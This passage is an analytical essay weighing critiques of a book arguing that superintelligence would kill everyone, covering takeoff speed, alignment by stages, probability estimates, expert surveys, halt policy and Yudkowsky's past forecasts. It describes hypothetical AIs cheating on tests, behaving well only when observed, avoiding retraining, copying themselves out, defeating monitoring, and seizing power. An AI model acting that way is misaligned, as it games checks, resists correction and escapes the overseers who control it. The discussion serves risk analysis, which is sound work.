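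These replies are persuasive against the idea that a gradual transfer of power is safe. Even in a gradual transfer, there would be some point after which people would lose a conflict with their AIs if the AIs started one, and people might not know which release had taken them past it. The exception is a world in which people, together with AIs they can trust, always remain strong enough to defeat a misaligned one. That is a real possibility, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to argue that it won't happen.

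### Whether the argument needs a fast takeoff

MIRI's older writings relied on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that is good at AI research builds a better AI, which builds a better one still, and so on. If this took a few days, people would go straight from AIs too weak to teach them much to one so strong that they could not survive it.

Collier argues that the book's near-certainty still depends on such a fast takeoff, and that the book gives it only two sentences, in the introduction. Yudkowsky read an earlier version of her review and told her that his arguments don't depend on it. She later withdrew the word "FOOM", slang for the explosion, because it overstated what the book requires. But she maintains that the argument needs a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors.

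Harms checks this against a summary of the book written by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. He finds that the steps from the possibility of superhuman machines to an AI's reasons for seeking power would hold however fast AI improves. Mowshowitz says the book explicitly does not rely on an intelligence explosion, and both point out that Sable wins without one. An AI certainly doesn't need to improve explosively to be dangerous.

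Harms also objects to treating "continuous" as if it meant "slow". *AI 2027*, a scenario that Collier cites as more moderate, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion. Gradualists also cannot rule out a sharp break. Bensinger reports that Christiano, who probably did most to popularise the expectation of smooth progress, gave a hard takeoff a 30 percent chance in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later lost.

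Collier replied to Harms that Sable's story is discontinuous anyway. Its makers leave it to think overnight for sixteen hours, and in that time it works out how to escape. Another reader showed that she had some details wrong. For example, earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and engineers had given Sable its private language for reasoning. Bensinger added that Yudkowsky and Soares modelled the overnight run on a real one, in which OpenAI's model o3 took the ARC-AGI test of abstract reasoning. Steps of that size are common in AI, and over several years they add up to a fairly smooth curve.

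But a third reader observed that Collier's point still holds after the corrections. During that night, Sable's thinking changes in a way that stops its makers' monitoring from working. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this by contrasting the AI's "deep capabilities" with the "shallow tricks" that restrain it. Collier replies that this is "just a decision about how to use adjectives". She is right that calling a safeguard shallow doesn't show that it will fail. Her opponent's better argument was that safeguards have already failed, but she thinks companies fixed most of those faults, or could have with a little work.

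Without a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to think that lessons from weaker AIs will not be enough. In reply to Collier, Harms agreed that the book fails to show that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He also called it "dumb" to defend the book by saying that it only covers present alignment techniques, because the outcome depends on how good the techniques are when somebody builds a superintelligence.

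### A different world before superintelligence

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, has a similar main complaint. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic risk for a general audience, but rates the third part, on what to do about it, somewhere between okay and awful.

Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in today's world. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, or after people have used quite powerful AIs for some time. By then, researchers would have had much more practice at getting AIs to do what they want, and would have seen many of them do noticeable harm by accident. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares must also claim that none of this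 changes the outcome. They believe it, but Shlegeris finds almost no argument for it in their book.

Shlegeris's second objection bears directly on the first critical try. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares reason about arbitrarily intelligent AIs when they should consider barely superintelligent ones, because their arguments are much weaker for those. The first AI able to defeat humanity will probably be barely able to do so. If people survive that AI, they may be able to use it against the dangers of the next. He does not find this very comforting, since he also sees substantial risk from AIs well short of superintelligence.

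MacAskill describes how the intervening AIs might help. Humans first align, or at least control, an AI slightly below their own level. With that AI's help, they do the same for one at about human level, and then use both to help with the next. The supervisors get stronger at each stage and only have to handle an AI one step beyond them. Christiano likewise thinks no foreseeable way of building AI would require a leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training their systems as intelligence rises.

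Christiano also doubts that AIs will hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to strike. Developers constantly train them to do impressive things, and gradient descent would weed out any that held back. This is a good reason to expect an AI's skills to be visible, but a weaker reason to expect its intentions to be. An AI could do every task as well as it can and still conceal what it would do if it had a chance to win.

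Even Mowshowitz, who defends the book, sees hope in the intermediate stage. Yudkowsky once expected AIs to pass very quickly from the level of a village idiot to Einstein's, and they have taken longer. Mowshowitz thinks years or even months with AIs in that range could be very valuable if people used them well. But he thinks what people now call slow progress is still fast enough to leave only one try, and that people are ignoring plenty of warning signs before it.

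Aaron Scher, commenting on Shlegeris's review, compares today's alignment research to alchemy and describes the plan as going from there to a successful first moon landing in about three years. On reflection, though, he considers it only "moderately crazy". Shlegeris complains that Yudkowsky and Soares did not answer the most thoughtful versions of the plan, but he admits that hardly anyone had published those versions. It's hard to blame Yudkowsky and Soares for not answering them.

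Bensinger expects people and AIs below the superhuman level to make basically no progress on alignment if companies race ahead. He thinks the problem requires a new understanding of how intelligence works, and that people with weak AIs would mislead themselves instead of finding it. He argues that an AI that isn't smart enough to notice that its own preferences conflict with human flourishing is probably not smart enough to do the research properly. If so, MacAskill's chain would fail at its first step. But an AI may be able to do the research before it can notice such a conflict. A person can be excellent at mathematics without having examined their own motives, and AIs have so far been much better at some kinds of work than at others.

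### A series of five systems

Suppose a company builds five AIs, each moderately stronger than the last.

| AI | What it can do | How it fails | What its developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write short programs | It cheats on its tests | To keep some tests secret |
| 2 | Run projects that last for weeks | It behaves well only when it recognises a test | To disguise tests and monitor its reasoning |
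| 3 | Do much of the company's research | It copies itself to an outside server, where staff find it | To secure their computers better, and that retraining the second AI did not remove the motive |
| 4 | Outperform most human experts | It tries to seize a data centre and loses | How an AI behaves when it rebels too early |
| 5 | Defeat humanity | It rebels and wins | Nothing they can use |

A company that had seen the first four failures would be far better prepared than one that built the fifth AI straight away. But the monitoring that caught the fourth AI has to recognise a plan by a cleverer one, and the training that made the fourth AI cooperative has to work on an AI that would gain by rebelling. If the company uses the repaired fourth AI to check the fifth, the repair has to be genuine.

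Bensinger illustrates the difficulty with a general whose army gains one soldier a day. Although the army grows gradually, tests of the general's loyalty while he is too weak for a coup may be poor evidence of what he will do when he is strong enough. Harms suggests that the first AI able to win might also be the first to scheme seriously, because scheming does not help weaker AIs achieve their goals. He finds this hard to judge and has heard people argue both sides.

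The dispute can be put in numbers. Suppose developers miss a serious flaw in the first AI with a probability of 40 percent, and learn enough from each AI to halve this for the next. The chance falls to 20, 10 and 5 percent, and reaches 2.5 percent for the fifth. Now let *q* be the probability that these lessons don't carry over to an AI that could win, and assume that the fifth AI is then certain to have a fatal flaw. The chance of disaster is

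*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.025

The result is about 12 percent if *q* is 10 percent, and about 51 percent if *q* is 50 percent. To get a 95 percent chance of disaster, a reader has to put *q* at about 95 percent. The earlier successes hardly affect the result once *q* is high. So a pessimist can accept that people will learn a lot from the first four AIs, but needs strong reasons to think that those lessons will fail at the fifth.

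The best argument for gradual progress is that small steps may lower *q*, because an AI barely able to win would resemble one that fell just short. But small steps may not help enough. In Bensinger's example of the general, an extra soldier greatly changes what the general stands to gain while hardly changing the general himself. The comparison is less apt in that developers can, if imperfectly, look inside an AI and retrain it from an earlier state, which a king can't do with his general.

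### Insufficient or irrelevant

Collier says the one-shot argument assumes that studying current AIs can't teach people anything about superintelligence. Bensinger and Harms reject this reading. They think current work is relevant but insufficient. Bensinger compares slower AI progress to giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold, which would improve their chances, but not by much.

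The comparison with alchemists persuades only readers who already agree that present methods are hopeless, because no amount of work with furnaces and acids could have turned lead into gold. Nobody has shown that alignment is impossible in the same way, and Yudkowsky himself thinks people could achieve it with the right textbook.

MacAskill accepts the correction and asks how anyone can be so confident that the work will be insufficient. That work includes everything people will do from now until superintelligence, with help from AIs at about human level, and whatever they do with extra time they might gain by controlling misaligned AIs or making deals with them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference, which requires them to know that all of this will fail. MacAskill does not see the case for that. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between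 1 and 10 percent, depending on how it is defined, and favours many partial measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

A commenter reversed MacAskill's question, asking why anyone should be confident that the work will be sufficient. Which question matters depends on what a person is trying to justify. Someone who wants companies to stop needs only to show that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the companies will succeed. Shlegeris says he would fully support the similar claim that it is unclear whether people will survive and that developers should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low. But someone who says that everyone will die has to answer MacAskill's original question, and the replies to him offer analogies and reasons for worry but nothing that shows that failure is nearly certain.

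### How fast AI has progressed

AI models have improved quickly since the book came out. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

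Doubling every 3.6 months means growing by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

each year. At that rate it would take just under two years to get from 27 hours to 2,000, roughly the hours a person works in a year. A curve like this can be perfectly smooth and still leave people very little time to learn from one system before the next arrives.

OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026) gives another measure, the company's record of pretraining loss, which is the error its models make when predicting text they have not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) used these figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and training, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI added that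 AI could conceivably bring a sudden surge of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

This weakens one of Collier's reasons for doubting a fast takeoff, that AI had followed fairly predictable scaling laws. It fits Bensinger's view that a trend line in AI usually holds for a few years and then is replaced by another. MacAskill guessed that after AIs fully automated AI research, a year would bring three to five years of progress at the 2025 rate, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger acceleration. His guess could still be right, because a sevenfold change in one measure of error is not the same as seven years of progress in a single year, but progress on that measure has already sped up considerably.

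Neither measure shows a sudden leap from harmless to lethal AI. Neither provides evidence about *q*, because METR and OpenAI measured what models can do, not whether alignment methods that work on one model will work on a much stronger one. Some of METR's results favour MacAskill. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so AIs have become useful for research before becoming able to take over. Alignment research is harder to score than those tasks, although METR found models improving on hard-to-score work as well. The difficulty of measurement, which METR's title mentions, is a problem for both sides, because developers who can't tell how capable their next model is may not know they are about to make the critical try.

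## Turn the steps into a probability and ask what it implies

A reader who finds every stage of the argument uncertain still has to combine the stages into one judgement. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He reaches that figure by naming five things that could prevent the disaster and estimating how likely each is to do so if the others have not.

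| What could prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss frightens people into shutting the AIs down | 60% | 40% |
| The AIs turn out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

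The disaster happens only if all five fail, so he multiplies the last column:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6 percent

He uses "disaster" to mean that misaligned AI kills everyone or takes power from them. He thinks there is perhaps a further 8 percent chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. He finds even 2.6 percent appalling, and says he is an optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject.

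### What multiplication does to confidence

Bentham's Bulldog uses the same arithmetic against Yudkowsky and Soares. If a disaster requires five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 77 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the disaster, a person has to be about 99 percent sure of every step. It is therefore inconsistent to be nearly certain of the conclusion while admitting real doubt about two or three of the steps.

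But the steps may not be independent. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds, and each step has a 95 percent chance of going wrong if it is hard and a 65 percent chance if it is easy. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five go wrong is now

(0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 44 percent

If a single unknown fact settled all five steps, the chance would be 80 percent, so correlation between the steps strengthens the pessimist's case. Such correlation is plausible here, because if ordinary training fails, more sophisticated training will probably be hard to get working too.

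Yudkowsky calls ignoring this the multiple stage fallacy. His example is the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, or less than 2 percent overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75 percent. Passing the early stages would be evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and Silver should have accounted for that when he chose numbers for the later stages.

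Yudkowsky adds that people who reason in stages often overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. He says they also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

Multiplying the stages is valid, because the probability of *A* and *B* together is always the probability of *A* times the probability of *B* given *A*, and the same holds for any number of stages. The charge of fallacy is therefore fair only when the critic can point to a number that ignores what we would have learned from the earlier stages, or to a stage that isn't necessary for the disaster. Bentham's Bulldog says he avoids the fallacy because each of his numbers assumes that the other safeguards have failed.

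Max Harms of MIRI replies in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying so isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog supports his 70 percent estimate for better alignment methods by citing training AIs by reward in many different environments. But the 70 percent applies only if that kind of training has already failed. If better methods would then have only a 40 percent chance of working, the total doubles to 5.2 percent.

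Harms also thinks 60 percent is far too high for a shutdown after a near miss. An AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and keep a technology that already exists banned more or less permanently. At 80 percent each, the chance of all five is 33 percent. Making both changes raises the total to about 8.7 percent. Harms is using his opponent's method against him, and his own calculation has the weakness he complains of, since an event frightening enough for everyone to notice would also make it easier to unite people and keep a ban in place.

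He has a better point about what the 2.6 percent measures. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence, and they hope that people will stop first. Bentham's Bulldog lowers his estimate for worlds in which people do stop, either from the beginning or after a scare. Without those two rows, his own figures give

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2 percent

for disaster if people build superintelligence and carry on. With better methods at 40 percent, it is about 14 percent. Harms's criticisms show that the estimate is fragile, but they don't bring it anywhere near 95 percent. He would rather ask only two questions, whether people will build it and whether it would be fine if they did. With only two numbers there is less room for small errors to multiply, but readers can't see as easily where the disagreement lies.

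### Many routes to the same end

Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about the story of Sable. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Marcus says that Yudkowsky and Soares "multiply out improbabilities". Their AIs decide to build biological weapons, they blackmail everyone in their way, everybody gives in, and the authorities never notice. He points out that a string of improbable events is very unlikely.

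Mowshowitz answers that the AI does not need every step to succeed, because it would try several things at once, keep backup plans and expect many of its moves to fail.

If an AI had three independent plans, each with a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 percent

Correlation between the plans lowers this figure. Suppose people are equally likely to be alert or careless, and each plan has a 10 percent chance of working if they are alert and a 70 percent chance if they are careless. Each plan still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to 62 percent. If all three depended on the same weakness, that chance would be 40 percent. Some correlation seems likely, because a single precaution, such as closely monitoring what AIs write and remember, would hamper several plans at once.

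Mowshowitz is right about the plot, but every version of it shares some steps. The AI must have goals that conflict with ours, be willing to act on them, and get far enough before anybody shuts it down. If each of these has an 80 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 51 percent. Multiplying that by 62 percent for the plans gives about 32 percent. Backup plans can make the AI likely to win once it is free to act, but they don't make the shared steps more likely.

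Marcus also doubts those shared steps. He summarises the book in three premises: superintelligence will inevitably arrive, it will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans, and nothing will stop it except not building it. He largely accepts the first but rejects the other two as stated, partly because today's AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replies that Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference, not malice. That answers the point about malice but not Marcus's doubts about the word "inevitably".

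Nostream, the reviewer who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, says that accepting any one of several objections to the book lowers the estimate a great deal. Mowshowitz thinks this treats the danger as a series of steps that is harmless once any one of them fails. He is right about steps such as using a particular weapon, since the AI can try another if the first doesn't work. But if alignment turns out to be easy, that would rule out most routes to an AI takeover at once.

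Harms lists other routes to disaster that Bentham's Bulldog's five steps leave out or keep separate. Someone might use an obedient AI to kill everyone, a single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage while the others behaved, or people might gradually lose out to AIs without any rebellion. These routes support the book's title, but not its argument about alien goals.

A pessimist can also abuse this way of reasoning, making any disaster look likely by listing enough routes to it and slightly overestimating the probability of each. Harms illustrates this by splitting the next hundred years into single years and giving humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each. The total risk is then 63 percent, and most of it comes from a made-up number for years like 2093.

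Rob Bensinger of MIRI applies the reasoning to the optimists by listing what he thinks MacAskill has to believe: that researchers helped by AIs can solve alignment, that they will have enough time, that the careful companies will make no serious mistakes, that the careless ones will become careful or somebody will stop them, and that whoever controls superintelligence will use it well. He finds it hard to be more than 90 percent confident that all of this is true, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. Five independent premises would each have to be about 98 percent likely for the chance that all five are true to reach 90 percent.

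Bensinger says that merely counting five premises would be the multiple stage fallacy, but his list has one of the faults Yudkowsky warns about, because survival may not require all five. Researchers need less time if alignment is easy, and companies need less self-restraint if governments slow them down. MacAskill also denies believing several of the premises, and he points out that Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin.

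### Three questions without numbers

Kraus doesn't assign probabilities to his three open questions, which are how hard alignment is, how likely the AI would be to win a conflict, and how many years remain before superintelligence. The answers are connected, and this is easier to see from the questions than from a list of percentages.

On alignment, Kraus examines the book's comparisons with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small errors can ruin everything. He accepts that they are informative but doubts they settle much. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is worse than nuclear weapons because it can copy and improve itself. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons were developed from explosives, while AI so far has developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

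On whether the AI would win, he argues that people could strengthen each of the obstacles that Sable overcomes. Companies could guard their models' weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful AI writes. He also doubts that a superhuman AI could quickly invent microscopic factories, especially if it were only moderately superhuman.

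The answer to his last question affects the other two, because what happens in the years before superintelligence changes how hard alignment is and how well people can defend themselves. He finds it implausible that society would ignore the danger during those years. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation.

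The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* records that Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models. These actions give Kraus some support, but the government's order restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from building stronger ones.

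Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5 percent is premature, but that it is equally premature for sceptics to declare victory. He adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys provide a rough check on all these estimates, if we pay attention to who answered and what they were asked. The best-known figure, a median of 5 percent among AI researchers, comes from a 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) explains that the survey included several differently worded questions about extinction. In answer to one of them, 1,321 researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their mean was 16.2 percent, about three times the median, because a minority gave much higher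 figures.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Reported in 2026 | Nearly the same as in 2023 | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
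| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 241 language models | Reported in November 2026 | Same as in 2023 | About 10% |

The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. The people at the summit mostly work on existential risk, so they probably already considered it serious. Even so, their median was 25 percent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. One of them put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, so a single figure for both can hide a large difference.

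The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, not about extinction specifically, so its figures would include a sudden extinction but not a loss of control in which no one died. The experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

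*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, some of it about this debate, so their answers are not independent and are better evidence of what people have written than of what will happen.

Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, have tended to give lower figures, usually below 1 percent. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed such risks over several months. Even without seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of their estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent.

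Most of these questions also include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, while the book's thesis assumes that somebody does. If someone gives the disaster a 5 percent chance and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligence, their figure for the thesis could be up to 10 percent. One question in the 2023 survey assumed AI that outperforms humans at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 percent of respondents to that question gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

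None of this proves Yudkowsky wrong, since most AI researchers do not specialise in this question and superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress. But near-certainty is hard to maintain among informed people who disagree. Suppose somebody is 99 percent sure of disaster, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the critics are right and the true risk is 20 percent. Their overall estimate should then be

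0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 20 ≈ 83 percent

By the same calculation, a sceptic who starts at 1 percent should move to about 5 percent. A person can stay at 99 percent only by giving almost no weight to researchers such as Christiano, who have worked on the problem for years.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. He has said that nobody has an even chance of winning the lottery just because "either you win or you don't". This is a good argument against treating 50 percent as the default. But we can calculate a lottery's odds from the number of tickets, and nobody knows how many ways there are to build a superintelligence or what share would be safe.

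### Whether the halt needs near-certainty

Bensinger says the exact figure matters little to MIRI's practical aims. In an exchange with Buck Shlegeris, he called agreement on slowing down, monitoring chips and involving governments "overwhelmingly more important" than whether the risk is 20 to 50 percent or much higher. He also says nobody would let their family board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Mowshowitz likewise thinks a large chance of losing to a superintelligence is reason enough not to build one.

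*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does not rest its case for a halt on near-certainty either. It cites estimates such as a 20 percent chance of catastrophe from Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

MacAskill estimates the risk at 1 to 10 percent, but he defends his preference for many partial measures using a wider range of 1 to 40 percent. He also wants governments to be able to slow AI development later. He worries that campaigning for a halt will distract people from easier improvements, or make them give up because they think a halt will never happen. He recalls failing to persuade someone who could have doubled all philanthropic spending on AI safety. That person equated AI safety with stopping AI, and thought stopping it was a dumb idea.

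One reader replied that MacAskill's easier improvements are not really improvements if they leave the risk above 50 percent. Another asked how small measures could add up to several decades of delay. Both replies concern how much the measures would achieve rather than how large the risk is.

Shlegeris agrees with Bensinger that weaker claims would be enough for most decisions. But he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares lead with a much stronger claim, which he and MacAskill reject and which he thinks the book fails to justify. If Bensinger is right that policy does not depend on that claim, then Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove more than their proposal required.

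### What a halt would have to achieve

An example with invented figures shows what the decision depends on. There are about 8.3 billion people alive. Suppose that attempting a halt has a 20 percent chance of preventing the disaster, and that its costs (delayed medicines, lost growth, conflicts over enforcement) are as bad as 100 million deaths whether or not it works. The attempt is worth making if

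risk × 0.2 × 8.3 billion > 100 million

which is true whenever the risk is above about 6 percent. So the halt does not need anything close to certainty, though it would fail this test at Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent.

Suppose MacAskill's alternative, a set of partial measures, removes a quarter of the risk and does harm equivalent to 10 million deaths. The table gives the expected loss under each policy, in billions of deaths or their equivalent.

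| Risk if nobody acts | Do nothing | Partial measures | Halt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.22 | **0.17** | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.76 | **0.61** |
| 50% | 4.15 | 3.12 | 3.42 | **2.60** |

On these figures, MacAskill is right that partial measures do better than a halt if only one is possible. But at a risk of 10 percent or more, having both is best, so his objection depends on whether campaigning for a halt crowds out other measures.

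The chance of success matters as much as the risk. If an attempted halt had a 2 percent chance of working and did the same harm, the risk would have to exceed 60 percent to justify it. A failed halt could also make things worse by stopping careful companies while careless ones caught up. If failure raised a 10 percent risk to 12 percent, the expected loss would be about 0.90 billion, more than if nothing were done. But a proposal that governments ignore does far less harm than a halt they attempt and then abandon.

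Near-certainty does affect the choice between policies. Somebody who expects a 99 percent chance of disaster even after companies and researchers have tried everything short of a halt must believe that those efforts remove at most one percentage point of risk. For that person, a halt is the only policy worth much effort. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this position, which explains why they show so little interest in smaller measures.

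Someone could reach the same position from a much lower estimate by arguing that the risk is 10 percent and that only a halt would reduce it. MacAskill says this view is logically possible but that he doesn't know anyone who holds it. Its defenders would have to show that partial measures don't work, but not that everyone is almost certain to die.

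## Check the authors' past predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares's published arguments can't make anyone else as confident as they are, and their defenders attribute the difference to long experience. Experience can justify confidence that a person can't fully explain. A doctor may recognise an illness before she can explain how, and we believe her because her earlier diagnoses were mostly right. Someone who asks for the same trust about AI needs a comparable record. Critics have therefore reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasts about technology, some more than twenty years old, but they do not discuss Soares's.

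### Christiano's challenge

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano offers to compare forecasts with Yudkowsky on any questions that Yudkowsky thinks would show the value of his 20 years of experience. Christiano would also accept a random set of questions, on which he expects Yudkowsky to do slightly worse than himself. If Yudkowsky's intuitions don't give better forecasts on any questions, Christiano thinks readers should be very sceptical that those years taught Yudkowsky much.

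Christiano allows that someone can have sound intuitions without having made forecasts. A mathematician may develop a good sense of which theorems are true by proving many similar ones. But if two experienced mathematicians disagree about a theorem, they settle it with a proof, so by the same standard Yudkowsky would still need to give his critics careful arguments. Christiano knows of no other achievement, such as a finished technical project, that could replace forecasts or arguments.

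Checking past predictions is fair, but only some forecasts would test whether a person understands how a superintelligence would behave. Someone could understand this and still be no better than anyone else at predicting AI systems' test scores next year.

### The dated forecasts

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published the same day as Christiano's post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed several of Yudkowsky's old forecasts. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a long time on AI risk. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

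Yudkowsky made some of his forecasts as formal bets. gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues record the terms of bets between LessWrong users in the site's *Bets Registry*, and Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes a later bet.

| When | Yudkowsky's forecast | Odds | Outcome | Who raises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "a 95% chance of getting nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020" | 95%, with even odds by 2012, later 2010 "or earlier" | Wrong | Garfinkel |
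| 2001 | His team's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010" | None | Wrong | Garfinkel |
| 2008 | If somebody builds a superintelligence without attention to "Friendliness", the world will end | He took $10 and owes $1,000 if it survives | Open | gwern and colleagues |
| 2009 | "the Higgs boson will not be showing up" | None, but he bet $25 at even odds | Wrong | Christiano |
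| Published 2013 | A small team with "new deep insights" will build a self-improving AI in a basement | None | Wrong so far | Garfinkel, Christiano |
| 2021 | An AI will be capable of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | At least 16%, against Christiano's 8% | Happened | Christiano |

Collier's review mentions two more errors by Yudkowsky. Like mainstream AI researchers at the time, he saw little potential in deep learning, and he doubted neural networks for years. Collier credits him with admitting this mistake. The other error is his old forecast that AIs would pass very quickly from a village idiot's level to Einstein's. The review doesn't give his wording or odds for either forecast, so readers can't tell from it how badly either one failed.

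### Nanotechnology and the race to build AI

Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), written when he was about twenty, he called it "the technology most likely to wipe out the human race". He feared a war fought with such machines more than an accident. He planned to build a superintelligence first so that it could prevent the catastrophe. He also wanted survival stations in space and a store of knowledge about AI that would survive a nuclear war if one came first.

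He was sometimes blunter. In a message of January 1999, *Re: Major Technologies*, he wrote that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive" and that someone would turn the Earth into "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. But he also wrote there that nanotechnology might arrive at any time or not at all. The claim that he predicted human extinction by 2010 is therefore slightly overstated. He predicted that the technology would arrive by about then, and that extinction was likely to follow unless somebody prevented it. The technology never arrived, so nobody found out whether he was right about the danger.

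The 2010 date for AI has a similar history. In the *Plan* it was a target, chosen so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology. He wrote that it was not the most likely date, and that at the rate of progress at the time he expected AI in 2020. By 2001 he had adopted 2010 as his forecast. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he explained that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected and that he had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

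He also had great faith in his own designs. His institute was developing a programming language, Flare, for the project. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Garfinkel isn't sure that Yudkowsky wrote those words. But according to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky seems to have thought as late as 2005 that a very small team could build a general AI using his theory.

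Garfinkel concedes that it may be unfair to bring up the work of a twenty-year-old, but he thinks the nanotechnology forecast is still informative because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's present view. In both cases, Yudkowsky is far more certain than other people that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky has disowned his writing from before 2003. Garfinkel complains that when Yudkowsky discusses his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to see the danger of AI, not why he was so confident in forecasts that failed.

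One forecast from 2000 should not count much against anyone's judgement today. It would count even less if Yudkowsky had explained what he now does differently when he feels sure of something.

### The Higgs boson and the brain in a box

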